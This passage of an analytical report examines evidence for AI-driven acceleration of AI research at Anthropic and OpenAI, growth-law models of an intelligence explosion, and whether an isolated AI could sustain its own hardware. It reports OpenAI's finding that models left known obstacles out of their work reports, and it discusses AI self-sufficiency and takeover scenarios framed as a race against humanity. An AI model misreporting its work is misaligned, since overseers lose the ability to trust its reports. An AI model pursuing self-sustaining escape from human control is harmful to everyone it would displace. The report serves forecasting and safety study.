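Anthropic also has more staff and chips than it had in 2024, so the acceleration could have other causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. Anthropic kept adding compute, as it had in the earlier period, but the growth rate did not rise enough to explain the change.

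METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. One simple interpretation is that AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the figure of 1.9, and everything else contributes about 0.2. On that reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without the additional help from AI, and AI would be multiplying that by about 1.6. Anthropic's staff already used AI in the earlier period, so this comparison doesn't give the total difference between having AI and having none.

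The 80% applies to October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

The writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's speedup may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached the company late, rather than from coding agents. Epoch's index for the whole industry began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and almost all of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount about a year later, then improved at a steady new rate, as OpenAI's had. Nobody credited coding agents for the 2024 change, because the agents of the time weren't good enough.

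The figure of 1.4 fits this explanation well. If other companies had already sped up in 2024, including them would raise the earlier pace and shrink the apparent acceleration. Mowshowitz, who thinks progress is accelerating, concedes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* some chance that Anthropic's new trend comes from catching up with OpenAI and shifting its focus.

There may also have been a one-time jump, as Robin Hanson suggested, because Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its Opus models. When dprkay redrew METR's chart, a jump at Mythos fitted the data well only if the slope afterwards was about 1.63 times as steep as before. On this reading, some of METR's 1.9 is a one-time gain and the rest is a real acceleration.

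Later data should help distinguish these explanations. If AI is driving the change, Anthropic's pace should keep rising as its models improve, unless new obstacles cancel the gain. If Anthropic has only caught up on reinforcement learning, its pace should stay near the new level or fall back. METR had evidence beyond the public index when it chose between the explanations, but it couldn't publish most of that evidence.

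### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the key evidence. In return, METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

Outsiders can check that the published index scores rise more steeply after October 2025, and they can fit other lines to the scores, as dprkay did. But they can't check the claim about training compute or repeat the calculation behind the 80%, and the detailed case against near-term bottlenecks is also unpublished. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It adds that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

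Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Withholding such details for safety is reasonable, but it makes the most worrying evidence the least likely to be published.

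Anthropic's public statements had suggested a smaller effect. In August, according to Benzinga (2026), the company reported that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. It also lowered its confidence in that assessment, because its best tests no longer registered improvements in the models. METR examined the public and private versions of that document for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. KSL quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

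On 5 November McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The analysis would be most useful if it gave the company's estimate of its pace without AI and the data behind that estimate, which the index scores alone can't show.

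### Code, research shares and OpenAI's intern

The companies' internal measures mostly track how much work AI does, and are less informative about what that work achieves. For example, Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. A company could reach 80% by having Claude write code that people would otherwise have written, or by merging four lines of low-value code from Claude for every line people write.

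Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since counting lines ignores quality. But Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output in every standard economic model he tried.

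In a simplified version of the calculation, research output depends on code, with a weight of one third, and on everything else. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by the cube root of eight, which is two. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The assumption about quality looks weakest, because AI makes it easy to write a long program where a short one would do.

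Claude's scores on Anthropic's technical tests have risen faster than the company's overall pace. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, each new model has to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast the following April. These figures are self-reported and unaudited. The training-code test also has a clear score, and agents do best on tasks that have one.

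Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring who directs the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from the trend that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that the research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Laboratories tend to hand over the easiest work first, though, so the remaining 74% may take longer.

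By OpenAI's own measurements, its automated research intern can do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still supervise it closely. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

That rate would be a serious problem if no people were there to help. If each such task has a 50% chance of needing help, an agent would finish ten in a row without help about once in a thousand attempts, and ten of these tasks amount to only a week or two of work. This calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and that the help was necessary, but some researchers may have stepped in just because it was quicker than waiting for the agent to find its own mistake.

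Ramez Naam thinks data of this kind should count for more than benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter tasks in real work than METR's time horizons suggest. He adds that from June to October, the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than forecasters' trends predicted. His argument uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has released less detail, so it doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate. But it is a reason to doubt that gains on easily checked tasks carry over fully to ordinary research.

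### OpenAI's "High" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released two models and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes how it tested them. OpenAI rated the larger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "High" for AI self-improvement and the smaller, GPT-6.2 Sol, below that level. Astra is the first model at this level that OpenAI has released to the public, though earlier internal models may have reached it.

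The ratings come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version rates a model High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The next level, Critical, requires fully automated AI research. A model could reach it either by being a superhuman research scientist or by letting OpenAI improve its models by a full generation, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so the current wording may differ.

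High therefore describes a strong form of assisted self-improvement, in which researchers still direct their assistants. Critical is much closer to autonomous self-improvement. Five times the 2024 pace is much faster than the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic, although the two companies started from different baselines.

OpenAI used five tests for the rating, and Mowshowitz quotes its descriptions of them. The model had to find out why past experiments at OpenAI failed, write faster small programs for the company's chips, cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve an existing model on a fixed budget, and compete on machine-learning problems. Mowshowitz singles out a huge jump on the small language model test. He doesn't think the tests alone give a good picture, but he finds them sufficient together with OpenAI's experience using the model internally.

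All five tests start with a problem that someone else has chosen. They measure the skills of a research engineer, which is what the High level requires, but give little evidence about research taste. They also don't measure how much faster OpenAI is progressing. OpenAI has its own version of Epoch's index for that, but Mowshowitz says the index contains too few models to show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is above the earlier trend.

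OpenAI found that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. A researcher who supervises dozens of agents mostly reads their reports, so these omissions could cancel some of the time the agents save.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to the Indian Express, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. But METR found that the company as a whole was progressing only about twice as fast.

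Some of the gap probably comes from the polls. METR regards them as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Today's tools are much better, so that slowdown no longer applies, but people may still misjudge the time they save. METR later had to redesign its trials because so many developers had adopted AI that it could no longer get an unbiased sample.

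"12 times as productive" also has no agreed meaning. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a strict definition. The company would have to be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up and have every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, at full quality and without burning out. Employees answering a quick poll were probably not making this comparison. The article's author thought a fourfold gain by this definition very unlikely and said that believing in it would drastically shorten his timelines.

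They may have been thinking of how long their current work would take by hand. That differs from the time AI actually saves them, because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher asks an agent for ten interactive charts, which would have taken her two weeks to make. The agent finishes in an hour, so she seems to have saved two weeks. Without AI, she would have drawn one simple chart in an afternoon and learned nearly as much. METR calls this task substitution, and distinguishes the gain on the old tasks, the gain on the new ones and the gain in the value of the work.

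A survey by METR (2026) of 349 technical workers found the same kind of gap. The median worker reported being three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 by March 2027. These are also self-reports, and METR suspects they are too high.

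Even if the reports were accurate, large personal gains could produce only a modest gain for the company because of Amdahl's law. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

Experiments also need chips. If all of Anthropic's researchers produced 12 times as much work while the company's compute stayed on its usual path, and progress were proportional to research labour raised to the power of 0.28, the pace of progress would double, because 12 to the power of 0.28 is about 2. Nobody knows the real exponent. The example shows only that a 12-fold increase in researchers' output is compatible with a doubling of the pace.

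Timing also explains some of the difference. The polls describe the newest model in October, while METR's 1.9 averages the year since October 2025, when Anthropic's staff mostly had weaker tools. Models also take months to train, so the work Model 4 makes possible will mostly show up in future models. If the polls are even partly right, acceleration could be larger over the next year.

Sceptics have also underestimated the gains at times. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. METR's figure is much lower than the employees' estimates but much higher than these researchers had predicted.

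### What the speed-up means without people

Assisted self-improvement has almost certainly begun at Anthropic, but the size of the effect is much less certain. A single year of faster progress can't show whether the gains will compound.

METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. But McCandlish summarises METR as finding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own," and the hundred-year race depends on those contributions.

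How much AI speeds up a laboratory doesn't show how close the AI is to doing the research without people. Suppose one laboratory has an AI that can do every part of the research but is, in total, only 90% as productive as the human staff. If the AI's output simply adds to the staff's, the laboratory runs at 1.9 times its old pace. Another laboratory has an AI that does 47% of the work instantly and none of the rest, and it also runs at about 1.9 times its old pace. If the staff in both laboratories stop working, the first continues at 90% of its old pace, while the second stops as soon as it needs something its AI can't do.

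Anthropic seems closer to the laboratory with the specialist, since people still make the most important contributions. But its models can attempt nearly everything, though they do some of it badly. A researcher may correct an agent because the project would otherwise fail, or because the agent would take three more hours to get there. A count of interventions doesn't distinguish these cases, which have opposite implications for the race.

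The speedup factor also multiplies a pace that people and suppliers were already sustaining. METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising partly because progress had depended so much on adding compute. In version A of the race, the supply of chips stops on the first day, so an AI side could use each chip twice as well and still advance more slowly than Anthropic did in 2024.

A laboratory could get more direct evidence by letting agents run a real research programme for several months without correction, then comparing the resulting model with one built by people and agents together. This would sacrifice a good deal of progress and carry some risk. Until a laboratory tries it, the best substitute may be to record the results of projects that researchers deliberately stay out of, including the failures.

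## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Anthropic's models have improved on certain tasks about twice as fast this year as in earlier years, according to a METR estimate that Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reported in November. That pace could keep rising, hold steady or fall. Better AI can do more research, which speeds up progress, but researchers find the easy improvements first, which slows it down. Economists weigh these two effects with a standard equation, and much of the argument about an intelligence explosion is over the value of one number in it.

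### The growth law

The equation comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. In it, A stands for the level of technology. For AI software, A usually means efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of ability. For example, the training time needed to match the early language model GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

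The law gives the rate at which A grows:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort, which combines the researchers' work and the equipment they use, and k is a constant that depends on the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces twice the progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling progress takes four times the effort, because people duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate a fixed team can achieve. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find.

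The number at the centre of the argument is r, which is λ divided by β. Suppose A has been growing at a steady rate for years. Each time A doubles, progress becomes 2^β times harder, so research effort must rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ) to keep the growth rate where it was. One doubling of A therefore costs β/λ doublings of effort, and one doubling of effort buys λ/β, or r, doublings of A. (When effort grows by a steady percentage, the running total of all past effort grows by the same percentage, so r is also the number of doublings gained from each doubling of cumulative research.)

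While people do the research, a high r doesn't cause an explosion. The number of human researchers doesn't rise automatically when software gets better, so a fixed staff slows down whenever β is above 0. The situation changes if AI does all the research on fixed hardware. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A, and the law becomes:

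growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If r is above 1, λ is bigger than β, so the growth rate rises with A and progress speeds up. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is steady. If r is below 1, each improvement makes the next one harder by more than the extra researchers it provides can make up for, so progress slows down.

For example, suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. With r = 0.5, β is 2. After the first doubling there are twice as many AI researchers, but progress is four times as hard, so the next two doublings take 24 and 48 months. With r = 2, β is 0.5. There are again twice as many researchers after the first doubling, but progress is only about 1.4 times as hard, so the next two doublings take about 8.5 and 6 months. After three years, A would have risen 4-fold with r = 0.5, 8-fold with r = 1, and about 68-fold with r = 2.

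With r = 0.5, the result is the straight line that Nathan Lambert expects. With r = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to only 41 months. A becomes infinite in the equation at that point, so something would have to stop the process before then.

Progress can be fast at first even if r is below 1. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but AI software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

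### Estimates of r from past software

Nobody can measure r for AI systems doing research yet, so Eth and Davidson use the records of human researchers. They compare how fast software improved in a field with how fast research effort in that field grew. Their main case is image recognition, where efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch estimated research effort by counting people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning, and put r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

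| Field | Central estimate of r | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Computing needed for training |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Data needed for training |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Efficiency, mostly without deep learning |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Efficiency, mostly without deep learning |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Efficiency, without deep learning |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | Speed on large problems |

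The last row is the roughest estimate. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while measures such as programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year.

Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures upward, because the figures leave out gains that come after the main training run, such as better scaffolds, and gains in what models can do rather than in what they cost. They think each omission could as much as double r. Their best guess is that r for AI software is between 1 and 4, with high uncertainty in both directions. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates a chance of about 50% that the software loop alone could sustain an acceleration, almost the same as the 49% in Karthik Tadepalli's simulations.

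There are three reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The image-recognition figure measures the computation needed to train a network, while the number of AI researchers that a set of chips can run depends on the computation needed to run each one, though OpenAI found that the two fell at similar rates for image recognition. Counting authors doesn't measure how good they are. More seriously, computing power was growing throughout, so some of the progress credited to the researchers may have come from their chips.

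The estimates also assume that AI systems doing research run out of ideas no faster than people do. A test by Cunningham and others at METR suggests they may run out sooner. An agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train quickly. Human work on this costs about $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. The agent found its first improvements more cheaply than that, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. This was one run on one task, but if other research behaves the same way, r for today's AI is lower than the human record implies.

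Whether progress accelerates depends on whether β is larger than λ. Harder ideas only mean that β is above 0. In the example with r = 2, progress accelerated even though ideas got harder with every doubling. According to the summary in Noahpinion, Garicano and Imas's evidence that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find makes an explosion less likely, but harder ideas alone don't show that β is larger than λ.

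### How strong the loop is today

The estimates of r apply to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of it. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage increase in an output when one input rises by 1%. Better algorithms make models more capable, capable models add to research effort, and that effort produces better algorithms. Multiplying the elasticities around this loop gives its strength. If the result is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. If it is below 1, the gains shrink with each pass around the loop and eventually die out.

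After some rearranging, the condition becomes:

r × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

The estimate puts r at about 1, because the efficiency of pretraining has tripled each year and research effort has roughly tripled too. The last term comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, where multiplying the effective computing power behind a model by 2.7 raises its score by about 6.5 points. For the result to exceed 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach that threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

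The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic's staff later reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain came from those 16 points, each point added about 9%, which puts the strength of the loop at a little under 0.6.

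Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker than it implies. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and they think the effect is growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that AI isn't in a self-sustaining acceleration yet, but that their model doesn't rule one out in the near future.

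This conclusion depends heavily on r. The figure of 1 uses an estimate of efficiency gains in pretraining alone. Another cited estimate, which covers every stage of development, has efficiency rising tenfold a year. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, r would be about 2.1, the threshold would drop from 15% per point to about 7%, and the reported 9% would exceed it. But research effort has probably also grown faster lately, which would lower r. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

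Company budgets offer another check. If a company spends its research money sensibly, the share it spends on an input shows roughly how much its research depends on that input. Cunningham and colleagues use this to express the gain from more capable AI as the share of research spending that goes on running AI, multiplied by a number between about 0.15 and 0.3 per index point. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach 15%. At 0.15, the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, and Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish it.

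### A reproduction number for improvements

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a recursive reproduction number for AI progress, similar to the number of people each patient infects in an outbreak. It is the extra research productivity that an improvement feeds back into development, divided by how much harder that improvement makes the next one. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

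Burtsev also accounts for gains that are lost before they reach the next model. For example, an improvement might make later research 20% more productive, but only half of that gain might survive testing and integration. If the improvement also makes the next one 12% harder to find, the reproduction number is 10/12, or about 0.83. If the laboratory got better at testing and 70% of the gain survived, the number would be 14/12, or about 1.17. The same model could therefore be on either side of the threshold of 1, depending on the organisation using it.

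Burtsev doesn't estimate the reproduction number's present value, and his scenarios illustrate the mathematics without forecasting dates. His most useful result is that the speed of progress doesn't show whether it is self-amplifying. More chips or more staff can make progress much faster while the reproduction number stays below 1, and a loop that has just risen above 1 may look like ordinary progress for some time. METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up is therefore only weak evidence about whether the acceleration will continue. Measuring the feedback would require data on how much each model generation helped to build the next.

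Several laboratories together can sustain self-improvement even if none of them could alone. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.8 further improvements there and 0.3 at the other, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Alone, each company would produce fewer than one further improvement for each one it made, but together they would produce 1.1. In the hundred-year race, the AI side would lose whatever it now gains from human laboratories, so a process that sustained itself before the separation might not afterward.

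### Disagreements about definitions and data

These estimates can be compared through r. Burtsev's reproduction number equals r if AI does all the research on fixed hardware, with no losses along the way. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by the strength of today's partial feedback from AI to research. So Eth and Davidson could be right that r is above 1 even if Cunningham and colleagues are right that today's feedback is too weak, because AI doesn't yet do all the research.

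The letter r means different things in different papers. Toby Ord's paper for Forethought uses it for the power of A, 1 + λ − β, in the equation for A's total yearly increase. In the two examples above, his r is 0 where Eth and Davidson's is 0.5, and 1.5 where theirs is 2. Both versions have their threshold at 1, but putting a value from one paper into the other's equation would give the wrong growth curve. Ord also points out that when A measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the number of AI workers, who need not be any smarter than the first ones. He regards that as something of a lower bound, since AI could also spend its effort on becoming smarter.

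People also mean different things by an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as growth to infinity in finite time, and treat self-sustaining acceleration as a weaker condition. Good's deduction has a gap, because under the growth law even fully automated research slows down when r is below 1.

Even when researchers agree on definitions, they disagree about the data. Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, which would leave a fully automated loop almost exactly on the threshold, while Eth and Davidson's range runs up to 4. Naam says the current loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That implies a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2, whereas Cunningham and colleagues calculate a little under 0.6.

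Much of that gap may come from how each of them measures AI's help. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2 corresponds to AI making research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the same 16 index points, rather than four times. The 1.6-fold rise in experiments per researcher at OpenAI, which Naam considers closer to useful research output than counts of code or tokens, is at the top of that range. Naam uses his own model, so this conversion is only approximate. Still, the loop is more than halfway to the threshold if the staff surveys are right, but a long way off if the experiment counts are the better measure.

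Naam also cites how often OpenAI's models finish real research tasks without help. They completed 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and they reached 80% success only on tasks of about that length. METR had estimated that Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. When Anthropic published the fourfold figure, it cautioned that productivity gains don't produce equal gains in progress, and that doubling its overall progress this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

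The experiment count doesn't capture any improvement in how experiments are chosen, and it averages over months in which AI was improving quickly. Naam's estimate dates from September, before METR published its finding about Anthropic's pace. If that finding is right, much of the evidence that the self-improvement loop is weak is already out of date.

### Can more researchers make up for fixed chips?

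The growth law uses a single number for research effort, but that effort includes both thinking and experiments. If hardware is fixed, whether r above 1 is still enough depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments.

Suppose that thinking and computing for experiments both start at 1, and research effort is their harmonic mean, 2/(1/thinking + 1/computing). If thinking grows 100-fold while computing stays the same, research effort rises only to 1.98, and no amount of extra thinking can raise it past 2. The loop then slows down however high r is. If research effort is instead the square root of thinking times computing, 100 times the thinking gives 10 times the effort, and effort has no upper limit. But doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies effort by only about 1.4, so r has to be above 2 before progress speeds up.

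Eth and Davidson's main reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and also train twice as many test models of a given size. The amount of thinking and the number of experiments then grow together, and the threshold returns to 1 in both examples. But this only works if small experiments remain informative. If an idea has to be tested at close to the size of the best current model, and that model always uses all the available computing power, the number of useful experiments doesn't grow.

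Some evidence suggests that small experiments are enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Eth and Davidson add that many AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and spend more time on methods that need little compute, such as better scaffolds. They also suggest that AI researchers might abandon today's experiment-heavy machine learning and design systems directly. This is speculative, because designing intelligence by hand has mostly done worse than training with more compute.

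But other evidence suggests that limited computing power could slow self-improvement. Epoch estimated that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues also describe work by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that new pretraining methods improved efficiency by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scales but only 1.5 times a year at small ones. If the best recent ideas help mainly in very large runs, a laboratory whose supply of chips stopped growing would gain less from them.

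An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues models an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If compute stays at 100, better algorithms raise capability until their quality also reaches 100, and then have no further effect. But they also offer a more hopeful explanation, that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their companies kept buying more chips. An AI side with fixed hardware would have good reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories do now.

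Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well labour and computing replace each other from what companies bought as relative prices changed. Both also co-wrote the September paper, which calls their results inconclusive. It proposes that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress, perhaps using AI labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. If doubling the staff alone would barely help, labour is a poor substitute for computing.

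### The time each cycle takes

The doubling times in the example with r = 2 shrink toward zero, but a new model takes time to train. Ord shows that if each generation takes a fixed time, growth can't reach infinity by any date, no matter how large each improvement is, because only a finite number of generations fit before that date. He also describes growth that is faster than any exponential yet never reaches infinity. That could happen, for instance, if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number rose.

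Burtsev finds a similar limit. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and six months between generations, an initial gain can multiply by at most 1.2 per generation, or 1.44 per year, even with unlimited research. Faster growth requires a higher reproduction number or less time between generations.

Eth and Davidson think cycles could get shorter because more efficient algorithms also speed up training. But a laboratory that doubles its efficiency can either train the same model in half the time or train a more capable one in the same time. It can't do both in full. In the hundred-year race, a delay of months per generation would rule out an overnight explosion but still allow a large lead.

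### How long an acceleration could last

A loop that starts above the threshold won't stay there forever. Any fixed set of chips has some best possible software, and r must fall to 0 as AI approaches it. Eth and Davidson doubt that this limit lies just above human ability. They estimate that a person's brain does about 10^24 basic operations between birth and adulthood, while the most powerful AI systems of early 2025 had used close to 10^26 in training. If brains can learn as much as they do with about a hundredth of the computing, AI training probably has a lot of room to improve.

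The limits on individual parts may come much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI speeds up the parts of model-building it is good at until the other parts limit further progress. By Amdahl's law, if AI could improve only one of two steps that each use half the computing power, overall efficiency could at most double. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already works at 50% of its maximum efficiency, research can at most double its speed.

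Burtsev's model produces something like Lambert's series of S-curves. The reproduction number falls below 1 as a research paradigm approaches its limit, and a major discovery can move that limit. Without such a discovery, progress slows even if r was well above 1 at the start.

A spurt might also stay within a few fields, as Naam expects. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the self-improvement loop needs only the narrow skills that improve algorithms, not the broad skills that produce most economic value.

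### AI that also improves its chips

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. Adding either chip loop to the software loop makes an acceleration easier to sustain.

Chips have a high r. According to Eth and Davidson, each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research has halved the cost of computing about seven times over the long run, and about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They warn that these figures are probably somewhat too high, because costs also fell as factories gained experience and grew larger. Much of the money also paid for experiments rather than researchers, so adding AI researchers alone might achieve less. Despite this record, progress in computing didn't explode, because cheaper chips didn't automatically produce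 more chip designers. Cheaper chips would, however, make it possible to run more AI researchers, who could then improve the chips further.

The threshold then applies to software and chips together. If one doubling of research effort produces 0.4 doublings of software efficiency and 0.8 doublings of computing power per chip, the number of AI researchers the AI side can run doubles 1.2 times. In this simple case, the two values of r add up, and progress speeds up because their sum is above 1, although neither value is high enough alone.

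The calculation assumes that AI can replace its old chips as soon as it has designed new ones. In practice, a factory must first make the new chips, and each cycle takes much longer than a software update. This delay doesn't change the threshold, but it limits how fast the combined loop can run.

Growth is easier to sustain by building more chips of the same design, because that needs no new ideas. If robots and factories can make more robots, factories and chips than wear out, their numbers can keep growing at a steady rate until materials, energy or space run short. Better software or chip designs would add to that growth.

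Money drives much of today's growth in chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a skilled office worker, who might bring in $20 or even $200 an hour. The profit pays for more chips, which bring in more profit. Cunningham and colleagues include this kind of loop, in which AI's earnings buy computing power and data, and show that it could push the total above the threshold when the software loop alone falls short. They expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

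Much of AI's past growth has come from hardware. *From AGI to ASI*, a report by Google DeepMind researchers (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on AI hardware by 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by 3. These multiply to about 11 a year, which the report rounds down to 10. Without better chips or more spending, only the factor of 3 would remain, and most of that came from human researchers with growing supplies of chips.

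In version A of the hundred-year race, the AI side would have no hardware loop, so its progress would speed up only if r for software were above 1. In version B, caretakers would keep making chips, and the AI could design better ones for them to build. But it couldn't earn money to expand production, so the growth of its computing power would depend on how many chips the caretakers supplied. Only in version C could the AI side run all the physical loops itself.

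## Whether AI could keep its own hardware running

An isolated AI could design better chips only if its existing ones kept working. In version A of the race nobody repairs them, and a side that has stopped functioning by year 100 scores nothing. Humanity could therefore win version A just by outlasting the data centres.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes a self-sufficient population of AIs that would not have this problem and could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. It would have to repair and eventually replace everything it ran on. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power plants. Cotra adds rarer dangers, such as geomagnetic storms, which could well occur within a century.

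Her definition depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be able to run the power grid through robots, but if people were still running it when they died, the AI might not build enough robots before the power failed.

### How long chips and servers last

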